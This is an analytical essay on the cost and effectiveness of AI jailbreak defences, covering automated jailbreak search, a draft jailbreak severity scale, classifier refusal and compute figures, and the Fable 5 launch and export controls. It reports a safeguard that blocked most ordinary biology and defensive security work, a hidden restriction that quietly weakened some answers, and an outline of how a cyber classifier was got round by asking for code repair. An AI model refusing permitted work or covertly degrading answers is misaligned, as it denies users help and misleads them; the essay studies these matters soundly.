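A developer also has to learn about a jailbreak before it can start on a patch. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that many developers offer no clear way to get a report to the right team. Its authors had to contact people they knew at the companies, which most researchers cannot do. They note that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a restricted programme for CBRN, and suspect that the difference is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. If so, reports may take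 longest to arrive in the fields where patch time matters most because projects are long.

A patch at one company does not protect another company's users. FAR.AI says in its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that models that fail its minimum standard are vulnerable to public techniques that other developers already defend against.

Developers could close some of these gaps by telling each other about attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, has set up a system for sharing threat information among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member. Gemini still failed FAR.AI's test in four of five domains even though Google is a member, so membership alone does not get known weaknesses fixed.

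### When software does the searching

Zhu and colleagues also report that an automated search got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers with little loss of capability. Anthropic's own staff ran the search, presumably with no risk of a ban, so the result is better evidence that such attacks are possible than of what they would cost an outsider.

Automation changes what a figure in human hours means. When people search by hand, each new jailbreak takes about the same amount of skilled work. With software, most of the work goes into building the tool, and each later search takes much less. Suppose a specialist spends 400 hours building a tool, at $100 an hour, and each successful search then costs $500 in model usage. The first jailbreak costs $40,500, about four times as much as one found by hand in the earlier example. But ten cost $45,000, compared with $100,000 by hand, and the total is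 cheaper with the tool from the fifth jailbreak onwards.

Patches lose much of their value once an attacker has a tool that finds jailbreaks. Each patch adds $10,000 to the costs of someone searching by hand, but it might add only $500 for someone with a working tool, provided that the tool also works on the updated classifier. The attacker could also share the tool. A patch might stop everyone who copied a single jailbreak, but anyone with a copy of the tool could look for another.

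However, automated searches are probably easier to detect if they send many requests that the classifiers block. If a search triggered 50,000 blocks and the developer closed an account after every hundred, the attacker would lose 500 accounts. At $20 each, they would cost $10,000, twenty times the usage bill and as much as the specialist's labour in the first example. In that case, the developer's ability to detect and link accounts would limit the attacker more than a lack of skill or time.

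A single number of hours is therefore not enough to describe an automated attack. Researchers would need to report separately how long the tool took to build, how much each further jailbreak cost and how many requests the system blocked along the way. The hours in Anthropic's bounty programmes mix these together, because participants probably used software for many of their queries. They are a reasonable guide to what skilled people achieved with the tools they had at the time, but not to how long the same people would need with a better tool.

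Developers can also run automated searches for jailbreaks, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, without losing accounts. But they have to keep finding and fixing weaknesses, because an attacker needs only one that remains unfixed.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft ratings

With so many factors involved, two people can easily disagree about how serious the same jailbreak is. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it roughly resembles CVSS, a widely used system for rating the severity of software flaws. Assessors give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

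| Score | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Cyberattacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target only | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated areas of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
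| Ease of discovery | Takes very heavy spending on model usage, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The Forum adds the scores to get an overall rating from low to critical, but it treats capability gain as the most important and uses it to set a minimum and a maximum for the others.

Simply adding the scores would not be enough, because very different jailbreaks can have the same total. In an invented example, one jailbreak makes a model as capable as an unguarded one and works for several tasks, but is difficult to find and use. It scores 3, 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 5. Another is widely available online and fairly easy to use, but gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. It scores 0, 0, 2 and 3, also for a total of 5. Capability gain limits the overall rating, so the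 second jailbreak cannot rank as high as the first.

The rating can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. If someone posts the first technique online, its discovery score rises from 0 to 3 and its total from 5 to 8. If a freely available model later becomes just as capable, the jailbreak's capability gain drops to 0. Neither change depends on the 100 hours the finder originally spent. A score of 0 means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through its usual policies and existing security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

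The research on capability loss helps assessors set the first score but isn't enough to settle it. Someone who assumed that a jailbreak would spoil the model's answers might score the gain too low. Based on the evidence from Zhu and colleagues, a jailbreak of a very strong model could deserve a 3 for answering questions. But the study tested only science questions and biology tasks. Cyberattacks often involve long sequences of actions, where the losses may be greater, so assessors would have to measure the loss in cyber tasks separately.

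Much of this framework closely follows Anthropic's earlier proposals. On June 30, Anthropic suggested four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easy the jailbreak is to weaponize and how easy it is to discover. It said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common framework, which it would use to decide how urgently to respond to a new jailbreak.

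In July, Anthropic turned the criteria into a five-level scale, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example if there is no quick way to block the technique, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

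Anthropic illustrated how the baseline moves with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have helped attackers greatly. The same result now would count as no gain, SecurityBrief UK explains, because ordinary scanners and existing models can find the flaw.

The Forum kept the same four ideas under slightly different names, along with the moving baseline. The main change is that a low capability gain can now limit the overall rating, whereas in Anthropic's draft only a gain of zero could. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, and the three partners it named in June are also members. A direct link is therefore likely, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the new version.

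The Forum advised against relying on the draft yet and invited comments until December 21. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also planned to test the draft on different jailbreaks. Those tests should show whether assessors at different companies give the same jailbreak the same score. Developers benefit from low ratings for weaknesses in their own products, and the capability gain score in particular leaves room for judgement.

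None of the four scores measures how many companies' models a technique works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scoring system, treats this as central to severity and rates a technique that breaks ten models higher than one that breaks a single model. A technique that works on several companies' models can remain useful to attackers until the last company blocks it.

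## What do the defences cost users and developers?

Classifiers wrongly refuse some users' requests, and running them takes extra computing by the developer. Anthropic has published figures for both since 2025. The extra computing has fallen steeply. The refusal rates have fallen too, but they measure different things, and in June 2026 people who tried Anthropic's most capable public model ran into far more blocking than those rates suggest.

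### Comparing the refusal rates

The last four rates in this table come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which gives the share of all production queries that each system refused.

| System | Forbidden content | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | CBRN weapons | Ordinary traffic refused | about 44% |
| Improved classifiers, 2025 | Broader than chemical weapons | False refusals | about 1.74% |
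| Improved classifiers, 2025 | Chemical weapons | Refusals added to the model's own | 0.38 percentage points |
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | CBRN weapons | Production queries refused | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | CBRN weapons | Production queries refused | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | CBRN weapons | Production queries refused | 0.036% |
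| Production system with probe | CBRN weapons | Production queries refused | 0.050% |

The seven figures are not directly comparable, so the almost 900-fold difference between the first and the last does not measure improvement alone. A system designed to detect only chemical weapons should make fewer mistakes than one that covers all four kinds of weapon, because it is not meant to block questions about viruses or reactors. The 0.38 percentage points in *Constitutional Classifiers* are an increase over the refusals the model would have produced anyway, whereas the later figures count everything the system stopped, which may include real attempts at misuse. The production system's false refusals are therefore at most 0.05% of traffic, although Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

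Anthropic measured that figure in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a developer runs a new system on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them, so users see no difference. The rate could be higher in active use, because people who see a refusal often rephrase the question and try again.

A classifier's refusal rate also depends on the traffic used to measure it. Anthropic set the exchange classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the classifier refused only 0.038% of production traffic. The separate classifiers, also set to 0.1% on WildChat, refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two systems tuned to the same refusal rate on a public dataset can therefore differ almost twofold in how often they refuse customers.

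According to Anthropic's summary, the production system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original classifiers' rate (0.05% compared with 0.38%). It is about 32% lower than the 0.073% rate of the rebuilt version of the original design. More than nine-tenths of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore occurred between two versions of the same basic design, which differed in their rules and thresholds. The newer designs stop more attacks at a low refusal rate, but they don't account for most of the fall in refusals.

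The production system also refused about 39% more queries than the cascade. This may be because its probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers do, or because the two systems handled different traffic. The gap is only 14 queries in every 100,000, and in return Anthropic got a system that uses much less compute.

### Rare attackers and common mistakes

A rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but it applies to a very large number of people who mean no harm. If users send 10 million harmless exchanges and the system wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, it blocks

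10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000

harmless exchanges. That number is the same whether the system also faces ten attackers or ten thousand. It does affect how much a block reveals about the person behind it. The share of blocks that are correct is

correct share = *A* × *d* ÷ (*A* × *d* + *H* × *f*)

where *A* is the number of harmful exchanges, *d* the share of them the system catches, *H* the number of harmless exchanges and *f* the false refusal rate. Suppose the system catches 95% of harmful exchanges. If there are 100 of them among the 10 million harmless ones, it makes 95 correct blocks and 5,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. With 1,000 harmful exchanges the share is about 16%, and with 10,000 about 66%.

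Better detection would hardly change the share, which would stay below 2% even if the system caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95. Cutting the false refusal rate by 90% would raise it to about 16%.

A developer that reviewed each block before acting on it would therefore spend nearly all of that time on innocent people. At five minutes each, the 5,000 wrong blocks alone would take about 417 hours to review. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence of misuse. If mistakes fall at random, someone who sends 1,000 harmless exchanges a year has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong block, but almost no chance of ten.

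False refusals are concentrated among certain users, though. A toxicologist who triggers the classifier once will probably ask similar questions again. If one exchange in 200 concerns chemistry or biology, and every false refusal falls in that group, an average rate of 0.05% becomes 10% for those exchanges and zero for the rest. These proportions are invented, but errors are bound to cluster this way because harmless science is much closer to the forbidden content than recipes or holiday plans are. A developer could report a very low average and still have a product that many scientists find unusable.

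### The computing bill

The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they guarded. Anthropic says its production system would add roughly 1%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a different scale, which sets the computing needed for the separate input and output classifiers at 100. On that scale, the exchange classifier needs 150, the cascade 27.8 and the production system 3.5. These numbers are percentages of the computing the older classifiers needed, not of the cost of running Claude. If the older classifiers still added 23.7% to the model's cost, the production system would add 3.5% of that 23.7%, or about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 1%.

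The 1% overhead also depends on which model the classifiers guard, because the same classifiers add a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model. Anthropic calculated the figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which is larger than Sonnet 4.5, the model it tested the system on. If a model cost a fifth as much to run as Opus 4 and the classifiers processed the same amount of text, the overhead would be about 5%.

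The cascade's small classifier processes all traffic and costs about a third as much as the larger one, which processes only about 10%. Together they cost about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of what the larger classifier would cost on all traffic.

Anthropic reports that its cascade is 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving comes from updating the larger classifier. The updated version was already three times cheaper by itself, thanks to a newer underlying model and more efficient software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the calculation predicts. The small classifier may cost a little more than a third as much as the larger one, or the calculation may leave out some costs.

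The same reasoning roughly reproduces the production system's figure. If running the updated larger classifier on all traffic would cost 50 on Anthropic's scale, running it on 5.5% should cost about 2.8, and Anthropic reports 3.5. Since the probe adds almost nothing, the total cost now depends mostly on how much traffic the probe passes to the larger classifier. A developer whose customers were mostly laboratories might have to pass on half of their exchanges, at a cost of about 25, nearly as much as the cascade.

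Several of Anthropic's savings have different baselines, so multiplying them together would count some of the same savings more than once:

| Claimed saving | Cheaper system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 times | Cascade | Single exchange classifier (150 ÷ 27.8) |
| 8 times | Production system | Cascade (27.8 ÷ 3.5) |
| 40 times | Production system | Single exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5) |
| 100 times | Experimental probe and classifier | The updated classifier run on all traffic |

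Of the first three figures, the 40-fold saving has the most favourable baseline, because it is measured against the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of any system Anthropic tested. The production system uses about 29 times less compute than the earlier separate classifiers. The 100-fold figure comes from an analysis of recorded exchanges, in which the probe and classifier together still stopped more attacks than the classifier alone. A saving that large requires the probe to pass on only about 1% of traffic. In the production system it passed on 5.5%, which reduces the saving to about 18-fold. Anthropic evidently chose to check more exchanges rather than save as much compute as possible.

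By the start of 2026, the extra computing that classifiers needed was no longer a strong reason to leave them off a large model. Wrongly blocked requests were still a problem, as Anthropic's next major release showed.

### Fable 5 and the fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with much stricter safeguards than those it had tested in December. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) to a less capable model. Users still get an answer, which at launch came from Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's best generally available model.

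Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the December rate of 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many exchanges and the figure covers cybersecurity and distillation as well as weapons. If every session had 20 exchanges, each equally likely to trigger the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, which is still about five times the December rate.

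The fallback helps explain why Anthropic would accept so many interruptions. Suppose a user values Fable's answer at $1.00 and the weaker model's at $0.80. The user loses $1.00 in value from a refusal but only $0.20 from a fallback, so the developer could make five times as many mistakes before users lost as much in total. This lets the developer set a lower threshold and catch more attacks. For a simple factual question, the two answers may be equally good, and the only harm is an irritating notice.

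Users still found the notice irritating. A journalist writing Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch, and the system switched to the weaker model. Fable answered the question normally by the time the article appeared. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the launch rules would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. An anonymous guest post is poor evidence of how often this happened, but Anthropic later named the same kinds of question when it announced improvements.

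Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Claude Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. At launch, Anthropic promoted Fable for drug discovery while sending biological and chemical research questions to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

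The angriest reaction concerned a restriction that Anthropic expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. When Fable detected a request related to building advanced AI models, it was meant to weaken its answer without telling the user. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust any answer in their field. Anthropic apologised within about a day and, according to Understanding AI, replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Users who don't know that an answer was weakened may build on it instead of rephrasing the question, trying another product or discounting the answer, so weakening an answer by mistake can do more damage than refusing outright.

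### What the August update changed

Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) argues that a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, and everyone would have had to wait for the model. Anthropic judged that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that a catastrophe would be far worse than a period of frustration.

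The fallback strengthens the argument. A biologist who asked Fable a question in June got an answer from the model that would have been Anthropic's best public one if Fable had stayed unreleased. The launch changed little for biologists and gave programmers and lawyers a better model. The argument doesn't justify keeping the broad block once a narrower classifier is ready.

Classifying biology requests is difficult because legitimate and dangerous work can involve the same steps. Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic divides requests into harmful, dual-use and benign, and blocks the first two groups. It also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but resemble dual-use work. At launch, this margin covered most ordinary biology.

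To block fewer benign requests, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected the largest improvement in everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting laboratory results, and expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical work. Blocked biology requests now went to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

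An 85% reduction leaves 15 of every 100 fallbacks. The safeguards had blocked almost every biology question at launch, so if people kept asking the same mix of questions, roughly one in seven biology questions might still have triggered a fallback after the update. The mix probably changed, because users who had given up on Fable would have returned with ordinary questions once it answered them.

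The average is misleading for professional researchers, because Anthropic continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. It said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist might have noticed no difference even as a student's interruptions went from constant to almost none.

It is less clear how much protection Anthropic gave up. If the new classifier is better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, it could allow more benign questions without missing more attacks. But if Anthropic also accepted a narrower safety margin, some disguised requests that the old classifier would have stopped might now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement includes no results from people trying to break it.

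None of the techniques FAR.AI tested was a universal jailbreak for Fable, but the tests took place before the update, when the classifier blocked almost all biology and most people interested in biology would not have wanted to use the model. The tests therefore don't show how well the updated classifier resists jailbreaks. Blocking almost all biology is much easier than allowing a question about blood tests while blocking a disguised question about weapons.

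In November, Anthropic replaced the model again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Biology blocks fell by about 40% and cybersecurity blocks by about 60%. If Fable 5.1 blocked requests only in those two categories, about three-quarters of its blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, and Opus 5 answers them instead.

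### How much a biologist loses

The loss from a fallback depends on how much better the restricted model is at the task than the fallback model. Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has the strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Comparing the two therefore shows what the safeguards take away.

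Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Opus 5.5, the best recent model in the less capable line, scored 58.7%. Someone whose work resembled the whole benchmark would lose less than one percentage point to the safeguards and still be far better off with Fable than with Opus. But the average is again a poor guide for a virologist, whose tasks could nearly all fall in the small part that Fable doesn't complete.

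Protein design is closer to the blocked work. On Anthropic's test of designing new proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 thus beat Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted model, and trailed Mythos 5.2, the newest, by only 2.5 points. Mythos 5.2's lead over the older Opus 5, which answers the biology requests that Fable blocks, could be larger. Opus users work with safeguards on, so their results would be lower than 82.6% if the safeguards interfered with the task.

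The same gap determines how much the block protects. If Opus can design proteins almost as well as Mythos, a legitimate scientist loses little when the system switches models, but so does an attacker who accepts the fallback. If Mythos is much better, the block denies more to both. A developer can't give researchers a fallback nearly as good as Mythos while withholding it from attackers who want the same kind of help, unless it can tell the two groups apart.

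### Access for vetted researchers

Developers have tried to do this by checking who the user is. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported at the June launch that Anthropic planned to give select researchers Fable without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards.

In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that people working in biology and chemistry would have only Opus-class models for now. Anthropic was working with the US government to set up access to its Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. It also offered scientists 10,000 one-year subscriptions, with standard seats free and premium seats at $15 a month, and up to $50,000 in usage credits per project. These offers lowered the price of the models biologists could already use, but did not give them access to Mythos.

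Anthropic's own scientists did not have to wait. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results the company obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus while it was blocking outside users from life-science research tasks in its most capable model. The delay gave Anthropic a head start in commercially valuable research, and false refusal rates do not measure the resulting disadvantage to its competitors. A developer does have to test dangerous capabilities before deciding who may use them, and its own staff are easier to supervise than strangers.

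By November, life-science organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers Opus and Sonnet models. Members get safeguards that are more permissive for biology, though some restrictions may remain.

Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, so the burden of vetting on approved users is mainly the application, the wait for a decision and the monitoring. Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which may put off a drug company with unpublished results. An alternative that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure was still in private testing in November.

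OpenAI also offers less restricted services to select institutions through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The institutions must have service agreements with OpenAI, which reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

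Both programmes are easiest for established institutions to use. A university or a large drug company has compliance staff, security policies and a legal department that can negotiate an agreement. A student, a retired scientist or a two-person company may have an equally legitimate question but no practical way to prove its legitimacy. Even for Anthropic's free seats, a principal investigator or someone in an equivalent post at an academic or non-profit institution must register.

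Vetted access also gives attackers another target. Someone who would need weeks to find a universal jailbreak might instead steal a researcher's password or recruit an employee of an approved organisation. Monitoring and data retention make this riskier for the attacker, which is a good reason to keep them even though they burden honest users. If a developer approved thousands of organisations with weak account security, the classifiers on the public model would matter much less.

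Anthropic pays for the classifiers' computing and may pass this cost on to customers, but few would notice because it is about 1% of running costs. Prices fell between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Most of the remaining burden falls on researchers outside the access programmes, who pay the same price as everyone else but get answers from an older model for much of their work.

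## Do the results hold outside chemistry and biology?

Most of the evidence on guarded systems comes from tests on chemical and biological weapons. Protection could extend to other subjects if classifiers built for one domain also made the model harder to break in others, or if developers trained new classifiers for each domain. The spillover from existing classifiers seems to be very small. Developers have trained classifiers for cybersecurity with some success, but these block much more legitimate work than the ones for chemistry and biology.

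### Little protection carries over

Britain's AI Security Institute tried to jailbreak the same model for biological misuse and for other harmful purposes. According to Davies, his team took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak in biology and about ten minutes in the other categories. At $150 an hour, that is about $750 of labour for biology and $25 for the others. In both cases, the institute counted an attack only if the forbidden information it drew out was nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

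Davies attributes the gap to the work companies have put into protecting a narrow set of requests. A monitor built for biology, for example, may not flag anything else. AISI did not measure each safeguard separately, so extra refusal training in biology could explain part of the gap. Differences in model intelligence can't explain it, because both tests used the same model.

This is one comparison on one unnamed model, and Davies does not list the other categories. If his team attacked biology first, its familiarity with the model would have made the other categories easier to attack, exaggerating the difference. But that could hardly explain a thirtyfold gap, and FAR.AI's results show a similar pattern for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which resisted attacks only in biology.

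The lack of spillover is partly deliberate. Anthropic trained its chemical-weapons classifiers to ignore other harmful requests, such as one for a fake ID. This narrow scope keeps false refusals low, but it also means the classifiers don't protect against fraud.

Outside the guarded domains, an attacker may face little more than refusal training. AISI reported in December 2025 that basic jailbreaks anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a category that the developer had tried to protect. Davies thinks this explains why public impressions differ so much. A company can truthfully report that a new model is hard to break, and users can post harmful answers from it soon afterwards, because the report and the answers cover different subjects.

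More capable models will not necessarily close the gap. AISI points out that they may even be easier to attack if they can interpret disguised requests that their weaker monitors cannot.

### Why cybersecurity is harder

A defender looking for a flaw in a program reads the same code as an attacker and asks many of the same questions. After repairing the flaw, the defender needs to test the repair. An obvious test triggers the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the new one. Such a test can be very similar to a proof of concept, which is code that shows someone could exploit a flaw.

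Anthropic describes much of this work as high-risk dual use. Security professionals are often paid to imitate criminals by breaking into a client's systems. In Anthropic's view, the difference is who does the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't establish either from the text of a request, since anyone can claim to have permission.

Suppose that *A* attackers and *D* defenders use a model. An attacker sends a particular request with probability *a*, and a defender sends it with probability *d*. The chance that a given copy of the request came from an attacker is

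P(attacker | request) = *A* × *a* ÷ (*A* × *a* + *D* × *d*)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a request, *a* and *d* cancel out, leaving *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*). With 10 attackers and 990 defenders, the chance that the sender is an attacker is 1%, which is what the developer would have guessed without reading the request. A classifier given only the text must therefore block all 1,000 people or let them all through. A larger classifier or more training data would not help.

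Real requests differ more than this, so classifiers can still tell some of them apart. Asking to chain several exploits together against a live target is much more suspicious than asking to check a file for mistakes. But harmful and harmless requests probably overlap more here than they do for chemical weapons, which have few harmless uses. AISI suggests more generally that misuse with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend against. Biology falls somewhere in between, as Anthropic's trouble with vaccine research showed.

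A leak may also help an attacker more in cybersecurity. A biological weapon takes many steps to make, but a single working exploit for widely used software could do serious damage. The attacker can also run the code and quickly see whether it works, whereas a mistake in a laboratory procedure might set them back weeks. But defenders can fix a software flaw once they know about it, and the same models help them do so.

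### The blocking margin on Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model (Anthropic 2026, system card). Fable was for general use and had additional safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

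Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests much as it sorts biology requests. It blocks harmful requests, ambiguous ones and, as a safety margin, some that are probably benign. Requests to find vulnerabilities count as ambiguous because their purpose could be defensive. Anthropic made the safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin gives the developer some room for error when an attacker disguises a request. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and gives a clearly harmful one 85. A disguise has to lower that score by 35 points if the system blocks everything above 50, and by 65 points if it blocks everything above 20. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 20 and 50.

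Under this scheme, Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches the margin, or sometimes ambiguous work, but not the harmful core. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help.

The classifiers were good at recognising undisguised security work. In Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8 because the system kept routing the tasks to Opus. Security professionals quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* said that the safeguards had become a joke in their field on launch day, when people could not get help with basic defensive tasks. Anthropic had conceded in its launch statement, which CyberScoop quoted, that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

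### The Amazon report

Within about two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had a way around the cyber safeguards. Neither company has published how many hours the work took, or whether the researchers had started on an earlier version.

Anthropic says that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and has given the fullest outside account. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then needed several manual steps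 to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

People familiar with Amazon's concerns described the result differently, telling Axios that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, since the same script can test a repair and demonstrate the flaw. Security teams often use proofs of concept to understand and fix vulnerabilities.

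### The export controls

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat.

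The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., three days after the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

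David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the government would lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks rejected the company's view that the problem was minor. He argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon had to be serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

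A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the government had presented no details and the company had never refused to fix anything. It is unclear from the public record who is right. Semafor, which Tom's Hardware cites, also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised that suspicion in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

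### Could Anthropic meet the demand?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, argues that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today. The company had aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, limit other jailbreaks to narrow uses, and monitor the model closely enough to stop attacks that succeeded. It had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although customers disliked this. Anthropic wrote that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

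The statement adds that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This supports the claim that finding one required a lot of effort. It has little bearing on Amazon's finding, which was narrow and evidently took much less effort.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic, writing that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report because the model was doing what defenders need it to do, and any attempt would only make it worse at repairing software. An open letter calling for the controls to be lifted said that models like Mythos are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could review code in much the same way. Fortune (2026) counted about 100 signatories from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe. The letter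 is useful evidence of what security professionals do with other models every day. According to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is weak evidence about that report.

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the vulnerabilities Fable had identified. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic's proposed severity scale assigns its lowest class to jailbreaks that add nothing to what other tools can do.

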